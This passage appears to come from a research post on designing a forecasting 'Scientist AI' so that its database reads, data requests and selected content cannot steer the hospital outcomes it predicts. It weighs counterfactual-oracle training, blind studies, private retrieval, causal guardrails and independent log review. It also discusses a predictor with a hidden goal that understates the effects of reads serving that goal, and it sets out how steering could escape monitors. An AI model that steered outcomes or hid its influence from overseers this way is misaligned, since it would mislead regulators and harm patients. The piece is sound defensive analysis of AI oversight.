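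The criticism shows that somebody has to run experiments, but not that the predictor has to request them. The first use Bengio and colleagues listed for Scientist AI in their 2025 proposal was helping human scientists make faster progress. The regulator could ask the predictor how likely a blood study is to produce worrying results if the drug is harmful, and how likely if it is harmless. People would then calculate the study's expected information gain themselves and decide whether to run it.

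The predictor still has some influence over which study people choose, since it supplies the numbers. But it now gives those numbers as answers, so a guardrail can screen them, people can compare them with the results of past studies, and training penalises errors in them. A request the predictor makes partway through its work has none of these safeguards. The drawback is mostly delay, because a person has to think of each study before anyone can ask the predictor about it.

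### Requests fulfilled without knowing why

If the regulator allows requests, it can try to keep the people who fulfil them from learning what the requests are for. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on the same forum, describes a related rule for producing training data: the people who label an example may see the question, but the system's output must not influence them. This rule is harder to apply to a data request, because the request is itself an output. The laboratory has to know which substance to measure, but not which drug is under suspicion or the predictor's estimate of how likely harm is.

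Numbering the samples would hide the patients' identities, but if the laboratory receives 400 requests for liver tests on people who all take the same drug, someone will probably work out the reason. Adding 400 patients from each of nine other drugs would hide which drug prompted the study, as long as the hospital used the same procedure for every drug it investigated. This would increase the number of tests from 400 to 4,000. Testing blood left over from earlier appointments would avoid the 3,600 extra blood draws, but only for patients who had recently given blood and whose consent covered this use.

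It is harder to withhold information from patients than from laboratory staff, because a study usually needs patients' consent, and they can't give it properly without knowing what the study is about. The hospital also can't ignore every result. If a test shows that a patient's liver is failing, a doctor has to treat that patient, and the treatment changes the outcome the predictor may be forecasting. The hospital could set a danger level in advance and send results above it to a doctor outside the study. The remaining influence would then come from medical need rather than from the predictor's estimates.

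The review committee would also have to judge every request without the staff's help, because staff who don't know a request's purpose can't object that it makes no scientific sense.

### Training on reads that nobody saw

Training on outcomes that were settled before the predictor read anything gives it no reward for steering, but old records become less relevant as medicine changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to learn from current events without being rewarded for influencing them. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated process waits for the outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. If E is the event that the answer stays hidden, I_E is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, and R is the usual reward for accuracy, the oracle earns

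R′ = I_E × R.

It can only gain from its answer when nobody reads it, so its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody did.

This extends to reads only if E means that nobody who could affect the outcome saw the reads or the answer before the outcome was known. On the ward, opening the useless file would then leave the chance of a case at 50 per cent and the loss at 1 bit. Reading the laboratory results would still reduce the loss to 0.29 bits, so training would reward only the informative read. The screen, the alerts and the bills would have to stay hidden, and the predictor must not be able to tell which occasions count. Data requests don't fit this scheme, because somebody always sees them.

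Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their version on 26 fictional companies with profits from 0 to 25. When the forecast was public, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A small neural network trained only on hidden forecasts learned to predict profits almost perfectly when the forecast was hidden, but its error on public forecasts never fell to zero. For example, a company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. A forecast that allowed for its own effect would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Across all 26 companies, even a network that had learned the hidden-forecast profits exactly would have a typical error of about 4.4 on public forecasts.

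The hospital would face the same problem if its staff could see the reads during normal operation. The predictor would describe a ward where nobody had seen the reads, while the staff were in fact warning patients. This kind of training therefore works best if the hospital also hides the reads during normal operation.

Training this way is also slow. If 1,000 wards each ask for a forecast every month and the system hides 1 in 100, it can train on only 120 forecasts a year, and the wards never see those 120. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a discussion of the design, one commenter worried that learning would be extremely slow if hidden episodes were rare. Another suggested training on a fixed dataset first and using the hidden episodes only to keep up with changes. That seems more practical, because 120 forecasts a year might be enough to correct a predictor that is already good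 but not to train one from scratch.

A second predictor could undo the protection that hidden reads provide. If one company hides its reads on a ward but another company's reads stay visible, the staff may still react to those reads before the outcome. A commenter on the counterfactual-oracle post pointed out that separate oracles might learn from each other's influence unless their owners used the same random draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise advise against putting a hidden question to another oracle.

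*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes doing the erasure only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so real answers don't have to be hidden. For reads, this would mean choosing each file as if nobody could see the log. Every ward would still get its forecast, but the model would need to be right about what happens when nobody looks, which would be difficult to check without some hidden episodes.

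### Hiding the query from the database

Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods that let someone fetch a record without the host learning which one. A simple version uses two servers with identical copies of the data. Suppose the predictor wants record 2 of four. It asks the first server to combine records 1 and 3, and the second server to combine records 1, 2 and 3. The servers combine records bit by bit so that two copies of the same record cancel out. When the predictor combines the two replies, records 1 and 3 cancel and record 2 remains.

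The predictor picks the first set at random, then adds or removes the record it wants to form the second. Each server sees one of 16 equally likely sets, whichever record the predictor wants. With 50,000 records, each server has to combine about 25,000 of them for every lookup. If the two hosts compare the sets they received, they can identify the record. Other versions need only one server, which computes on an encrypted request. In the basic form, that server has to process every record, because skipping one would reveal that the predictor hadn't requested it.

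This partly closes the first route. The host can't infer a suspicion from the records the predictor fetches, though it still sees when and how often the lookups happen. The predictor's operators have the query before it is encrypted, so a nurse who watches their screen can still see it. The host also can't check whether the predictor had permission to open a particular patient's file. For a hospital's own database, where the host and the operators are often the same people, a monthly copy would be simpler and prevent more of the influence.

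### Asking what a read would cause

Instead of preventing all influence, the scaffold could ask for a forecast of it. Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to treat each released answer as an intervention, something done to the world, and to forecast what follows. Their guardrail compares the predicted odds of a harmful event H with and without the release. The same comparison works for a read r in context c:

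Δ(r) = logit Q(H | c, do(read r)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no read)),

where Q is the predictor's probability and the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The scaffold blocks the read if Δ(r) reaches a set threshold.

A check made before the read would catch the earlier case that the original guardrail missed, in which an alarming read raised the chance of a death from 1 to 10 per cent before there was any answer to screen. The check would find an increase of 2.40 in the log-odds of a death and could stop the read.

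Small effects also add up. If the threshold is 0.1 and each of 50 reads adds 0.09, every read passes, but together they could add 4.5 and raise a 1 per cent risk to 48 per cent. Bengio and colleagues raise the same problem for answers and mention an overall risk budget as one solution. A total budget of 0.1 would allow 0.002 for each of the 50 reads, which is probably too small an effect to forecast reliably.

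The check relies on the component that the regulator is worried about. A predictor with a hidden goal could underestimate the effects of the reads that serve that goal. Fornasiere and colleagues would use a second instance of their system to filter harmful questions from users. A second instance could also screen reads, but it might share the first one's faults. The hospital can gather independent evidence by randomly showing or hiding some harmless reads and recording what staff do.

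Blocking a read isn't always the safer choice. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe by default and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. If the blocked laboratory results would have shown that the drug was injuring people, blocking them could let more patients be injured.

### What a restricted predictor fails to learn

The writer Gwern makes the best-known case against restrictions like these in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that systems that choose their own data will learn faster and be more useful than systems that don't. An agent can always decide not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool and sometimes much better.

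The possible gain is large. Suppose the drug harms the liver above some unknown dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, and each study reveals whether one dose is harmful. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the limit to within a milligram in seven studies. Testing random doses would take about 200 studies for similar precision. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε).

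But testing the middle of the range takes only a few lines of code. The gain comes from letting each result determine the next study, and a handwritten rule can do that without leaving the predictor any choice. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as a network that concentrates on part of an image, happen inside the computer and influence nobody. The argument is strongest against banning requests, and against reading everything in a fixed order when there is too much to read. It is weak against a fixed rule for breaking ties, because reads with equal loss are by definition equally good for accuracy.

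Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing the two kinds of system. Gwern notes that questions may be easier for an oracle to answer if it can simplify or control the world. Some of an agent's advantage in accuracy on the ward could come from prompting warnings, and a regulator shouldn't count that as better forecasting.

The economic argument is harder to answer. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so even an infinitely fast algorithm could only double the system's speed. If a committee takes ten days to approve a study that would otherwise take ten days, a competitor without a committee will finish in half the time. Drug regulators already accept such delays, but a company choosing between two forecasting services may not.

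Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more modest proposal that an agent should call an external tool only if it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning from what it already has. Their agent estimates its chance of succeeding without a tool and makes the call only if that chance is below a threshold. Their aim is to avoid wasted effort rather than to limit influence on people, and they also expect a system that looks up things it could have worked out to stop improving at reasoning.

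Fewer reads would leave a shorter record, but each remaining read would reveal more. If a predictor opens the liver files only when it has a reason to, seeing the read raises the staff's estimate from 20 to 67 per cent (first row of the table on routine checks). Reading the files for every drug reveals nothing but is wasteful by Wang and colleagues' standard. Efficiency and discretion therefore conflict if staff can see the log; otherwise, selective reading saves money and does little harm.

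### Who should see the log

Hiding the log from everyone would close the first route, but the people who oversee the predictor would then find it harder to notice if it opens files it has no reason to read or always chooses the study that favours one side.

A nurse who sees the predictor's searches on a live screen can report a strange one within minutes, but can also start warning patients just as quickly. Delaying the log until the regulator has decided and the outcome is known prevents reactions to it from changing either. Staff who read last month's log may still treat next month's patients differently, and if developers keep the versions of a predictor whose outcomes were easiest to predict over a year, that selection could reward this delayed influence.

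Delay also gives a fault more time to do damage. A predictor that wrongly opened 500 patient files an hour would open 12,000 in a day. An automatic limit of, say, 50 files per question would stop it without anyone watching, and staff would learn only that the predictor had reached the limit.

A summary can help overseers detect steering while revealing little that would influence staff. A nurse reacts to a search about one drug, while an overseer needs a pattern across many drugs. Suppose a random draw is supposed to settle ties between studies of types A and B. A quarterly report that type A won all 20 ties would be strong evidence of a fault, since a fair draw would produce that result about once in a million quarters. The report names no drug and carries at most 4.4 bits of information. It would miss a single improper search, so someone still needs access to the details.

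The log could go to a reviewer who has no patients and no part in the regulator's decision, and who can read all of it as it happens and stop the predictor. If the reviewer can tell the hospital only "continue" or "stop", each question passes on at most one bit. This looks like the best compromise, but it relies on the reviewer keeping quiet, which is difficult in a small hospital where the reviewer has lunch with the staff. Reviewers will also sometimes see signs that a drug is hurting people before the predictor has answered, and no decent reviewer will stay silent if those signs are strong enough. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand how strong they must be before a reviewer speaks up.

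If the reads come from a handwritten rule run on a fixed copy of the database, a reviewer can rerun the code on that copy, even months later, and check that it produces the same list of reads. Staff can then wait until the decision is final to see the log and still be sure that someone has checked it. This check is much harder with a learned rule and a live database, since both may have changed.

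The following table compares the remedies by what each does to the three routes.

| Remedy | Record of the read | Data requests | Content returned | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten query rule | Visible, but the predictor doesn't control it | The predictor doesn't control them | The predictor can't select it, though the rule may favour one side | Less flexible searches |
| Fixed copy, read in full | Reveals the question but no suspicion | Unaffected | No selection within the copy | Computation and older data |
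| No data requests | Unaffected | Closed | Unaffected | Some questions stay unresolved, or wait for people to design studies |
| Blind fulfilment | Unaffected | Partly closed | Unaffected | Extra tests and fewer people able to object |
| Training on unseen reads | Training doesn't reward its effects | Unaffected | Equal-loss choices remain | Slow learning and withheld forecasts |
| Private information retrieval | Hidden from the host, not from operators | Unaffected | Unaffected | Heavy server work and weaker access checks |
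| Forecasting each read's effects | Blocks reads with predicted harm | Can block harmful requests too | Can block it if the forecast covers the decision | Depends on the predictor's honesty and accuracy |
| Independent review, with a delayed log for staff | Closed to staff until the decision, if reviewers keep quiet | Reviewers can stop them | Reviewers can detect one-sided selection | Reviewers' time and slower warnings |
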